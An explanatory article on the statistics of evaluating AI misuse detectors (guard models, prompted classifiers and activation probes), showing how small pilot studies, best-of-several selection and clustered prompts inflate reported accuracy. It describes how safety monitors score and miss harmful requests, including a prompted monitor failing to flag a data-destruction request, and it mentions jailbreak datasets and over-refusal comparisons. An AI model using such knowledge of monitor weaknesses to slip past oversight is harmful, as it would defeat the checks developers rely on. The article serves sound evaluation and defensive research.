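# How small pilot studies overstate the accuracy of AI misuse detectors

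## Misuse detectors and how they are scored

A misuse detector scores a prompt or conversation for harmful use and flags it when the score passes a threshold. AI developers run these detectors alongside their language models to catch people asking for help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other serious harm. Developers also train the models to refuse such requests. However, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper on detecting cyber misuse, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge current refusal training too fragile to be the only defence.

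Researchers keep proposing new signals for misuse detectors, and many first appear in a pilot study, a small first study that here usually tests a detector on a few dozen prompts. The accuracy is often high in the pilot and often drops when somebody else tests the same signal on other prompts. The drop may come partly from the small sample, partly from reporting the best of several results, and partly from a change in the kind of prompt. Telling these causes apart requires some idea of what a detector outputs and how researchers calculate accuracy from that output.

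Whether a request is harmful is a judgement call, especially in cybersecurity. Anthropic sorts requests to its Claude models into four groups: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk dual use such as developing exploits, low-risk dual use such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign work such as debugging. An authorised security test and a real attack can involve identical steps. They differ in who is asking and with whose permission, and the prompt may not show either.

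### Three kinds of detector

A guard model is a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard set the pattern in 2023. It takes text and a list of hazard categories, and outputs a verdict and any categories the text violates. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guard models have 1 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and need a graphics processor to run at a usable speed. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model that screens each request before the main model receives it. Its labels name a policy category, but its developers reduce them to safe or unsafe for benchmarks.

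A prompted language model needs no special training. The developer takes a general-purpose model, writes an instruction that explains what counts as misuse, adds the text to be checked and converts the reply into a score or a decision. Teams convert the reply differently. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, asked three models for a whole number from 0 to 100. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used the model's probability that the input was harmful, while Kramár and colleagues used a yes-or-no decision. The distinction between prompted models and guard models is blurry in practice. Anthropic, for example, describes its real-time classifiers as Claude models that are either prompted or specially fine-tuned.

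Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of computation, most of which an activation probe avoids. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). An activation probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses about the simplest method for building one. It subtracts the average activations of 100 harmless prompts from those of 100 harmful ones and scales the result to length one, giving a direction $v$. A new prompt with activations $z$ gets the score $s = v \cdot z$, which measures how far the prompt lies towards the harmful side.

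Other probes are more elaborate. The one that Alfano and colleagues built at Reflection AI has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation, though it is still tiny compared with Beam, the language model it monitors. Probing can also be combined with prompting. Cunningham and colleagues tried appending a question about biological weapons to the user's text and probing the activations at the end of the combined text. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends prompted probing where there is computing power to spare, since it needs less training data. Developers can also use detectors in sequence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more computation.

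In one test conversation that Alfano and colleagues print, a user tells an AI agent that they are resuming a routine job of retiring a billing system, and asks it to check which machines it can reach. The probe's score stays below the threshold and the agent carries on. Then the user asks the agent to overwrite a database ledger with random bytes so that nobody can recover the contents. As Beam processes each token of the request, the probe takes the activations at one of Beam's layers, updates its memory and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Partway through the request, before the agent has begun to reply, the score crosses the threshold and the system raises a flag. The researchers had set the threshold beforehand so that the probe would flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate collection. Kimi K3, one of the prompted models, had a threshold set to the same target and did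 not flag the request.

### From scores to rates

Suppose a pilot study tests a detector on 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts, and the detector scores each one from 1 to 5. The figures below are invented.

| Score | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Detection rate if the threshold is here | False-alarm rate if the threshold is here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 80% | 10% |
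| 3 | 3 | 3 | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 97% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 100% | 100% |

The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. If the detector flags everything that scores 4 or more, it catches 15 + 9 = 24 of the 30 harmful prompts, a detection rate of 80%. It also wrongly flags 3 of the 30 harmless prompts, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Lowering the threshold to 3 catches three more harmful prompts but adds three more false alarms.

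A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, and the choice of threshold depends on whether the developer is more concerned about missed attacks or false alarms. Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests out of caution. It calls these requests a "safety margin", and it made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing their thresholds, because attacks are rare and they wanted to almost never disrupt ordinary users.

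AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) sums up all the thresholds in a single number. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. To compute it, compare every harmful prompt with every harmless prompt and give half credit for ties. The table yields 30 × 30 = 900 comparisons. The harmful prompt scores higher in 795 of them and ties in 69, so

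$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{795 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 69}{900} \approx 0.92.$$

A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. AUROC suits early research because computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It also doesn't depend on the base rate (the share of real traffic that is harmful), although the base rate matters a great deal once a detector is in use.

AUROC's weakness is that it gives weight to thresholds nobody would use. A detector that flagged half of all harmless prompts would be useless in a product, but its performance at that threshold still counts towards the total. Cunningham and colleagues therefore measured performance only at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, and Alfano and colleagues reported a partial AUROC that covers false-alarm rates up to 10%. The choice of measure can change which detector scores higher. On one public set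 of 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests, the Reflection AI probe had a higher full AUROC than the prompted model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (0.962 against 0.953) but a lower partial AUROC (0.867 against 0.893). A pilot study provides very little information about performance at false-alarm rates up to 10%. In the table above, all of it comes from the three harmless prompts that scored 4.

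### Training, selection and test prompts

Building and testing a detector takes up to three sets of prompts. Researchers fit the detector on the training set. They use the selection set, which most papers call the validation set, to choose settings such as the layer a probe uses, the threshold, and the wording of an instruction. They then measure the finished detector on the test set, and the result is a fair estimate only if nobody used those prompts for any earlier choice.

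Schwarz used separate data for training, selection and testing. He fitted his probes on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, used another 100 of each to pick the layer and the threshold, and ran the first test on 320 harmful and 250 harmless prompts he had not yet used. To pick the layer, he compared between 28 and 64 layers, depending on the language model, and kept the one with the highest AUROC. Alfano and colleagues used far more data, with 52,387 conversations for training, 6,390 for selection and 6,282 for testing, and they searched 648 combinations of settings across six probe designs. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times from different random starting values and kept the version that did best on the selection data.

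A prompted language model may have no training set, but researchers still choose settings such as the wording of its instruction. A researcher who tries nine wordings and keeps the best has made a selection, whether or not the paper mentions the other eight. With only a few dozen test prompts, it is also tempting to use the same ones to choose the wording and to measure the reported result.

The phrase "small sample" can therefore refer to quite different problems:

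- A small training set tends to produce a worse detector. That is a real defect, but it need not mislead anyone, since a large test set will reveal how bad the detector is. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* studies probes that learn from as few as one to ten examples of the behaviour they should catch, together with a large supply of examples of its absence.
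- A small selection set leads to poor choices of settings. Schwarz placed each threshold at the fifth percentile of 100 harmful scores, so the handful of lowest-scoring prompts decided where it went. Alfano and colleagues had 3,846 harmless conversations for setting a 5% false-alarm rate, and on the test set the rate came out at 5.4%. With 30 harmless prompts, 5% is one and a half prompts.
- A small test set does nothing to the detector. It makes the measurement of it uncertain. A probe trained on a million examples and tested on 30 harmful prompts may be excellent, but its detection rate can only move in steps of 3.3 percentage points, and a few unusual prompts can shift it a long way.

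Most of the trouble with pilot studies comes from small selection and test sets.

### What a pilot study can establish

A pilot study is a cheap way to find out whether an idea is worth testing in a more expensive study. It can show that the code runs, that two people can agree on which prompts are harmful, and that a signal is not obviously worthless. Thirty harmful and thirty harmless prompts are enough for these checks, but they are seldom enough to measure a detector's accuracy precisely or to rank two good detectors.

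Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It is a property of the study, but it is easily confused with the detector's accuracy because a "powerful" detector sounds like one that catches a lot. Suppose one detector truly catches 80% of harmful prompts and a rival catches 70%. A study that tests each on its own 30 harmful prompts has only about a 15% probability of detecting the gap, using the usual significance test, which would report a difference about one time in twenty if the detectors were equally good. With 300 prompts for each detector, the probability rises to about 80%, although the detectors themselves are no better. A study of 10,000 prompts can have ample statistical power and show that a detector is barely better than a coin toss.

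### Why a result can fall on re-testing

Suppose the pilot study reports an AUROC of 0.92 and a second team gets 0.80. Apart from mistakes, this gap has three possible causes, and more than one can apply.

*Chance error* is the difference between a detector's result on the particular prompts in a test and its result over all prompts of that kind. It can raise or lower the measured result, so chance error alone is no reason to expect re-tests to usually come out lower.

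*Selection of the best result* means that researchers tried several signals, settings or wordings and reported the one that scored highest. This favours results that chance pushed upwards, so the reported score tends to be too high. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the kind of prompts a detector was developed on and the kind it is later used on. Kramár and colleagues deliberately included such differences in their tests. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, and they took harmless training traffic from one Google product and harmless test traffic from another.

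The source of the prompts in a re-test determines which causes of a lower score it can reveal. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on a held-back fifth of the datasets that supplied the training prompts, and on datasets not used in training. If a detector does worse on fresh prompts from the original source, distribution shift cannot be the reason, which leaves chance error and selection. If it does worse on prompts from a different source, any of the three could be responsible, and the size of the drop does not show which.

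## How uncertain a result from a few dozen prompts is

Chance error is the only one of the three causes that a reader can estimate from the pilot study's own numbers. Suppose a team builds one detector, tests it once on 30 harmful prompts and reports the result, whatever it is. The detector flags 28 of them, a detection rate of 93%. Another 30 prompts of the same kind would probably have given a different figure.

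To estimate how uncertain a result from 30 prompts is, statisticians treat the prompts as a random draw from a very large population of similar prompts. The detector would flag some fixed share of that population, $\theta$, and the pilot study's estimate of it is $\hat\theta = 28/30$. A 95% confidence interval is a range around this estimate, calculated by a method whose ranges contain $\theta$ in 95% of repeated tests. The interval doesn't account for distribution shift.

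### Intervals for a detection rate

The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). For $n$ prompts it is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}}.$$

The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of prompts flagged and n is the number of prompts. If the detector flags 28 of 30 prompts, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 84% to 102%, even though a rate above 100% is impossible. If it flags all 30, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, which wrongly implies that the result has no uncertainty.

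The Wilson interval fixes both faults by calculating the standard error from the true rate instead of the observed one. It keeps every candidate $\theta$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. Solving for the two ends, with $z = 1.96$, gives

$$\frac{\hat\theta + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 28 of 30, the centre is 88% and the interval runs from 79% to 98%.

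The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the true rate at which a detector would flag 28 or more of 30 prompts only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which it would flag 28 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For 28 of 30 prompts flagged, the interval runs from 78% to 99%. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage, so the interval is usually a little wider than necessary.

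| Method | 28 of 30 flagged | 30 of 30 flagged | How often the interval contains a true rate of 95% (30 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 84% to 102% | 100% to 100% | 78% |
| Wilson | 79% to 98% | 89% to 100% | 94% |
| Exact | 78% to 99% | 88% to 100% | 98% |

The 78% in the last column is low almost entirely because of perfect scores. A detector with a true detection rate of 95% flags all 30 prompts about 21% of the time, and each time the normal approximation gives an interval that excludes the true rate.

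Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed that researchers treat language-model evaluations as experiments and report a standard error with each score, at a time when error bars of any kind were rare. He recommended the normal approximation, which works well for the larger benchmarks he had in mind. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, also supported error bars but argued against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred examples. In each experiment, they simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions with known true rates, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the data thousands of times, also fell short, while Wilson and simple Bayesian intervals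 did well.

The shortfall from 95% to 92.5% is an average over true detection rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A good detector's true rate is near the top of that range, where the normal approximation is worst. At a true rate of 95%, the normal interval from 100 prompts contains that rate only about 88% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that the normal approximation is fine when the sample is large enough, but they argue that it is hard to know beforehand how large is enough, and that the better intervals are about as easy to compute. SciPy, a free Python library, computes the Wilson and exact intervals in a line or two. The Bayesian calculation is just as short. It starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and updating on 28 flags and 2 misses gives a Beta(29, 3) distribution. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 79% to 98%, the same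 as the Wilson interval after rounding. The starting assumption is open to challenge, so the researchers also simulated models that mostly did well or mostly did badly. The Bayesian intervals generally covered the true rate at least as often as the normal ones.

### No false alarms in 30 prompts

If a detector's true false-alarm rate is $f$, the probability that it flags none of 30 harmless prompts is $(1-f)^{30}$. This probability falls to 5% when $f$ is 9.5%, so a detector that wrongly flags nearly one harmless prompt in ten could still plausibly flag none in a pilot study of this size.

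The same calculation for any $n$ gives the rule of three. Setting $(1-f)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-f) \approx -3$, and for small $f$ this is close to

$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. It is a one-sided bound with the whole 5% risk of error at the top, so it is slightly lower than the upper end of a two-sided interval (about 11% by Wilson's method). The rule also applies to perfect scores, so a detector that flags all 30 harmful prompts could have a true detection rate as low as about 90%.

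A clean result, one with no false alarms, is also nearly useless for telling low false-alarm rates apart. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% gets through 30 harmless prompts without an error 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% does so 97% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this comparison to tests of whether models produce harmful output. On 520 prompts, a result with no harmful outputs is 0.77 times as likely if the true rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%, which is very weak evidence for the lower rate. If the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, which is substantial evidence for the lower one. Kaur concludes that clean results on benchmarks of ordinary size provide considerable evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

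### The error of an AUROC

With 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts, AUROC averages 900 comparisons, which makes it look more precise than a detection rate from 30 prompts. However, the comparisons overlap. One unusually low-scoring harmful prompt spoils up to 30 of them at once. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a formula that takes the overlap into account. For a true AUROC of $A$, with $n_1$ harmful and $n_0$ harmless prompts,

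$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random harmful prompts both score higher than one random harmless prompt. $Q_2$ is the probability that one random harmful prompt scores higher than two random harmless ones. Researchers can count both from the data or use the approximations $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$, which assume that the scores are exponentially distributed.

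At an AUROC of 0.90, $Q_1$ is 0.818 and $Q_2$ is 0.853. With 20 prompts per class, the standard error is 0.051, so the 95% interval extends about 0.10 either way. With 200 per class, the standard error is 0.016, about a third as large, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

Adding prompts to only one class helps much less than adding them to both. Harmless prompts are easy to collect, so a team might test 20 harmful prompts against 2,000 harmless ones and report a sample of 2,020. The standard error is then 0.046, only slightly lower than the 0.051 from 20 of each.

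The formula can also be used to check whether chance alone could explain the hypothetical fall from 0.92 to 0.80 described earlier. If both teams used 30 prompts per class, the standard errors are 0.037 for the pilot study and 0.058 for the re-test. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.037^2 + 0.058^2} \approx 0.069$. The fall of 0.12 is about 1.75 standard errors, less than the 1.96 usually required for significance at the 5% level. Two honest teams could therefore get these results from the same detector on the same kind of prompt, although it would be somewhat unlikely.

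Confidence intervals for AUROC, like those for a detection rate, are unreliable near the maximum. At an AUROC of 1.0 the formula gives a standard error of zero, and at 0.97 with 20 prompts per class the interval extends past 1. In *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014) noted that many published alternatives also perform poorly when AUROC is high or the sample is small. They proposed treating AUROC as a single proportion, with an adjusted interval simple enough to compute on a pocket calculator.

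### Comparing two detectors

Researchers often want to know whether a new detector beats an old one, and differences are harder to measure than single rates. Suppose the new detector truly catches 90% of harmful prompts and the old one 70%, and a study tests each on its own 30 prompts. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{30} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{30}} = 0.10.$$

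The usual significance test detects a difference only if the observed gap is at least about 1.96 times the standard error, or 20 percentage points. The true gap is also 20 points, and chance pushes the observed gap above the true one about as often as below it. The study's statistical power is therefore about 50%, meaning it would miss this very large improvement about half the time.

Testing both detectors on the same prompts costs nothing extra and usually helps. Some prompts are easy for both detectors and some are hard for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out when researchers compare the results prompt by prompt. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error falls from 0.10 to 0.085 and statistical power rises to about 65%. When the two sets of results vary equally, the share of the variance that pairing removes equals the correlation, so a correlation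 of 0.5 removes half. (Miller gives a third in his worked example, which is an arithmetic slip.)

A paired test of two detectors requires knowing how many prompts only one of them flagged, not just how many each flagged in total. For example, a new detector might flag 27 of 30 prompts and the old one 21 of the same 30. The test uses only the prompts on which they disagree, because the others favour neither. If the new detector caught everything the old one did, there are six disagreements, all in its favour. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either, and the probability that all six favoured the same one would be $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or 3%, which is below the usual 5% limit. But the same totals could also come from eight disagreements favouring the new detector and two favouring the old one, and a split at least that uneven has a probability of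 11%.

Testing two detectors on the same prompts can also reduce the uncertainty in the difference between their AUROCs. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.04, the difference has a standard error of 0.057 when the detectors are tested on separate prompts, and 0.04 when they are tested on the same prompts and their AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) provides a table for estimating this correlation.

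Well-known comparisons of AI systems can also be inconclusive. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) re-examined OpenAI's claim that its o1 model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than existing models. They estimated the counts for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a published chart. On 250 harmless prompts, o1 answered appropriately 232 times and Claude 222 times, a gap that chance would produce about 12% of the time if the models were equally good. On 313 harmful prompts, o1's lead was clearly significant when an automated judge did the grading, but not when humans did. These tests treated the two models' results as separate samples, though both models answered the same prompts. A paired test might have found a significant gap on the harmless prompts, but it requires results for each prompt, and the chart showed only totals. Beyer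 and colleagues still consider OpenAI's overall finding sound, because OpenAI also tested on larger private datasets.

### How large the public datasets are

The same paper surveyed the public datasets used to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. These datasets are also an obvious source of harmful prompts for a detector study. They typically contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, according to the paper. Of the twelve it lists, seven are in that range, two are smaller (40 and 50 prompts), and AdvBench is just above it with 520. Only HarmfulQA (1,920) and CoCoNot (3,528) are much larger. Researchers often test on only part of a dataset, and the survey found evaluations that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, in many cases with little or no explanation of how the researchers chose them.

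Chance can shift results a lot in samples this small. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues also defend small datasets, arguing that attacks on language models can take hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so requiring large tests would exclude many academic groups, and that a big enough effect is visible in a small sample. If an attack succeeds on all 50 of its test prompts, the rule of three, applied to failures, puts its true success rate at about 94% or higher with 95% confidence. A small dataset can therefore show that an attack or a detector has an effect, but it can't reliably rank two good ones.

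### Related prompts and repeated responses

All the formulas so far assume that prompts are independent, but in many datasets they aren't. HarmfulQA, one of the two large datasets, is highly repetitive. Beyer and colleagues cite 20 of its prompts that all ask how to use cultural studies for some harmful end. A detector that recognises one of them will probably recognise most of the others, so the twentieth provides less new information than the first.

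The effective sample size is the number of independent prompts that would carry as much information as the related ones. For $n$ prompts in clusters of $m$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

The denominator is called the design effect. The correlation $\rho$ measures how alike the detector's results are within a cluster. If $\rho$ is 0, results for prompts from the same template are no more alike than results for any other prompts. If $\rho$ is 1, the detector flags either all of a template's prompts or none of them, so each template counts as a single prompt.

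Suppose a pilot study uses 30 harmful prompts, ten from each of three templates, and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$, so the 30 prompts give about as much information as 16 independent ones. Using 16 instead of 30 in Wilson's formula widens the interval around the 93% detection rate from 79%–98% to about 71%–99%.

A correlation of 0.1 may well be too low. Miller tested the effect of clustering for Anthropic models on MGSM, a benchmark of 250 maths problems that each appear in ten languages. Allowing for the clusters raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. This corresponds to a design effect of about 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions gave as much information as about 700 independent ones. With the same correlation, the pilot study's 30 prompts would be equivalent to eight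 or nine independent prompts. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the clusters tripled the standard error.

Miller's correction estimates the correlation within clusters from the data, which is feasible with 250 clusters but not with three. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that his clustered standard errors were too small on small datasets. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every dataset size. The Hanley-McNeil formula also assumes that cases are independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a medical meta-analysis that used the formula, cautions that it may understate the uncertainty when several lesions come from one patient.

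Running the same prompt repeatedly is an extreme case of clustering. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models, 20 times each, at four settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got different labels on different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the prompt's most common label across all temperatures 92.5% of the time. Agreement with the most common label at the same temperature ranged from 98.7% at the lowest setting to 90.3% at the highest.

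Some of this variation came from the labelling. At the lowest temperature, Qwen 2.5 7B gave word-for-word identical responses on all five runs for 154 prompts, but the judge labelled those responses inconsistently for 9 of the prompts. Larsen tested models that answer requests, not misuse detectors, but a detector that samples its verdict from a language model could be inconsistent in the same way.

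Twenty runs of 876 prompts produce 17,520 responses per model, but Larsen rightly based the intervals for these percentages on 876. Repeats average out the randomness in a model's responses and do nothing about the luck of which prompts are in the test. With $K$ runs per prompt, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{prompts}} + \frac{V_{\text{responses}}}{K}\right),$$

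where $V_{\text{prompts}}$ is the variance between prompts and $V_{\text{responses}}$ the variance between runs of the same prompt. Miller works through a case in which the probability of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so that responses vary a great deal. Even there, unlimited repeats remove only two-thirds of the variance. Thirty prompts run ten times each would be worth 75 prompts run once, far fewer than the 300 results suggest. The gain is smaller for a detector that nearly always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, and an activation probe reading a fixed prompt gains essentially nothing, because the activations hardly change from one run to the next.

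## Why selecting the best result inflates it

The intervals above assume that a team reports its result whether it is good or bad. In practice, teams often drop signals that do badly in a pilot study, and outsiders hear only about the ones that did well. Even if an estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated tests, the reported estimates can still be too high on average.

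This effect is called the winner's curse, a term that comes from auctions. In 1971, three petroleum engineers used the idea to explain why oil companies had earned so little from offshore drilling leases. Each company had to estimate how much oil a site held, and the highest bidder tended to be the one that had overestimated it most.

### Reporting only results above a cut-off

Suppose a detection signal has a true AUROC of 0.70. A team tests it on 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts and will write it up only if the measured AUROC is above 0.80. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.083 for the measured AUROC.

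To find the average reported result, treat the measured AUROC $X$ as normally distributed around the true value $\mu$ with standard error $\sigma$, so that $X = \mu + \sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The result passes a cut-off $c$ when $Z$ is above $a = (c-\mu)/\sigma$. With $\varphi$ for the height of the normal curve and $\Phi$ for the area to the left of a point, the average of $Z$ among the results that pass is

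$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid Z > a] = \frac{\int_a^\infty t\,\varphi(t)\,dt}{1-\Phi(a)} = \frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}.$$

The integral is easy because $t\,\varphi(t)$ is the derivative of $-\varphi(t)$. Converting back to AUROC gives

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X > c] = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}.$$

The second term is the inflation, and it is always positive. Here $a$ is 1.20, $\varphi(a)$ is 0.194 and $1-\Phi(a)$ is 0.115. About one pilot study in nine passes the cut-off, and the average AUROC among those that pass is $0.70 + 0.083 \times 0.194/0.115 \approx 0.84$. If a second team repeats the test on fresh prompts of the same kind and reports the result whatever it is, its expected AUROC is 0.70, an average drop of 0.14 even though nobody made a mistake.

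With 200 prompts per class, the standard error is 0.026 and the cut-off is 3.8 standard errors above the true value, so only about one study in 17,000 would pass by luck.

The inflation also depends on how good the detector really is. These figures are for 20 prompts per class and a cut-off of 0.80:

| True AUROC | Share of pilot studies that pass | Average AUROC among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
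| 0.60 | 1% | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 11% | 0.84 |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 97% | 0.90 |

The first three detectors are very different, but their reported averages are almost the same. By itself, a reported AUROC of 0.84 is therefore weak evidence of which one a team has. Knowing how common good detectors are helps, because good detectors pass far more often, and statistical corrections use this information.

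A confidence interval doesn't solve the problem. For the detector with a true AUROC of 0.70, the 95% interval contains the true value only if the measured AUROC is below about 0.83. About half of the results above 0.80 are higher than that, so when only results above 0.80 are reported, about half of the reported intervals miss the true value.

Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved general versions of these results for studies that report only statistically significant effects. They proved that the relative overestimate is always positive and shrinks as statistical power rises, which earlier researchers had shown only by simulation. When power is below 50%, the usual 95% intervals around significant results contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. A stricter significance cut-off makes the overestimate worse, even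 though it demands stronger evidence from small studies.

Results that pass the filter are inflated on average, but *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) points out that any particular one may still be close to the truth.

### The exaggeration ratio

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed a measure of this inflation called the exaggeration ratio, or Type M error (M for magnitude). It is the average absolute size of the statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect size. At 80% statistical power the ratio is 1.12, small enough to ignore for most purposes. It starts to climb steeply when power falls below 50%, and below about 10% power, significant estimates also start to have the wrong sign fairly often.

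In detector studies, the effect is often the gap in detection rate between a new detector and an old one. Two comparisons from earlier used a separate set of 30 harmful prompts for each detector. If the true detection rates are 90% and 70%, statistical power is about 50%, and the significant results show an average gap of about 28 points instead of 20, an exaggeration ratio of 1.4. If the true rates are 80% and 70%, statistical power is only about 15%. The observed gap has to reach 22 points to be significant, which is more than twice the true gap, so a significant result cannot be accurate. Significant results in this case show an average gap of about 27 points, an exaggeration ratio of 2.7.

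Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, showed the same pattern by simulation. He generated two groups of normally distributed observations whose true means differed by 1 standard deviation, ran a significance test, and repeated this 100,000 times for each group size. With 16 observations per group, statistical power was 78% and the significant differences averaged 1.14. With eight per group, power was 46% and the average was about 1.4. With four, power was 22% and the average was about 1.8. Across all the simulated experiments, significant or not, the average matched the true difference of 1.0. Each experiment had a single outcome chosen in advance and satisfied every assumption of the test, so the inflation is likely to be worse in real studies.

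A sample of thousands can still be too small if the effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin re-examined a 2007 study of 2,972 people which found that the most attractive parents had girls 56% of the time, against 48% for everyone else. The difference was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points, but earlier research on birth ratios suggests that any true difference is well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, significant results from a study of this size would be about eight times too large on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign. A benchmark with thousands of prompts has the same problem if the detectors being compared differ by a fraction of a point.

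The calculation needs a plausible value for the true effect from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may already be inflated. This limits how useful the ratio is for judging a single paper. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, objects that Gelman has since written that he would not use the method in practice and sees its value as mainly rhetorical. This is a fair criticism of the 2014 article, which recommended the calculation for routine use, but the arithmetic still shows what a design can measure.

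### Trying many settings in one study

The winner's curse can also arise without a cut-off, when a team tries several versions of a detector and reports the best one. An activation probe can have many versions, because a language model may have 32 layers, and at each layer the probe can read the last token, the average over all tokens or some other position. A detector that works by prompting a language model can also have many versions, because the prompt can be worded in countless ways.

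Suppose a team tries $k$ versions that are all equally good, and that the chance errors in their scores are independent. The best score is below $x$ only if all $k$ scores are, which has probability $F(x)^k$, where $F(x)$ is the probability for a single score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses this formula to prove that the best of two or more such scores is too high on average whenever the scores vary at all. For normal scores, the average of the best is

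$$\mu + \sigma m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ standard normal values. It is 0.56 for two values, 1.54 for ten and 2.07 for 32. If every version has a true AUROC of 0.70, the best one averages:

| Versions tried | 20 prompts per class | 200 prompts per class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 32 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
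| 100 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few versions. With the smaller sample, going from one version to ten adds 0.13, while going from ten to 100 adds only 0.08. A team can therefore overstate its detector's accuracy without a huge automated search.

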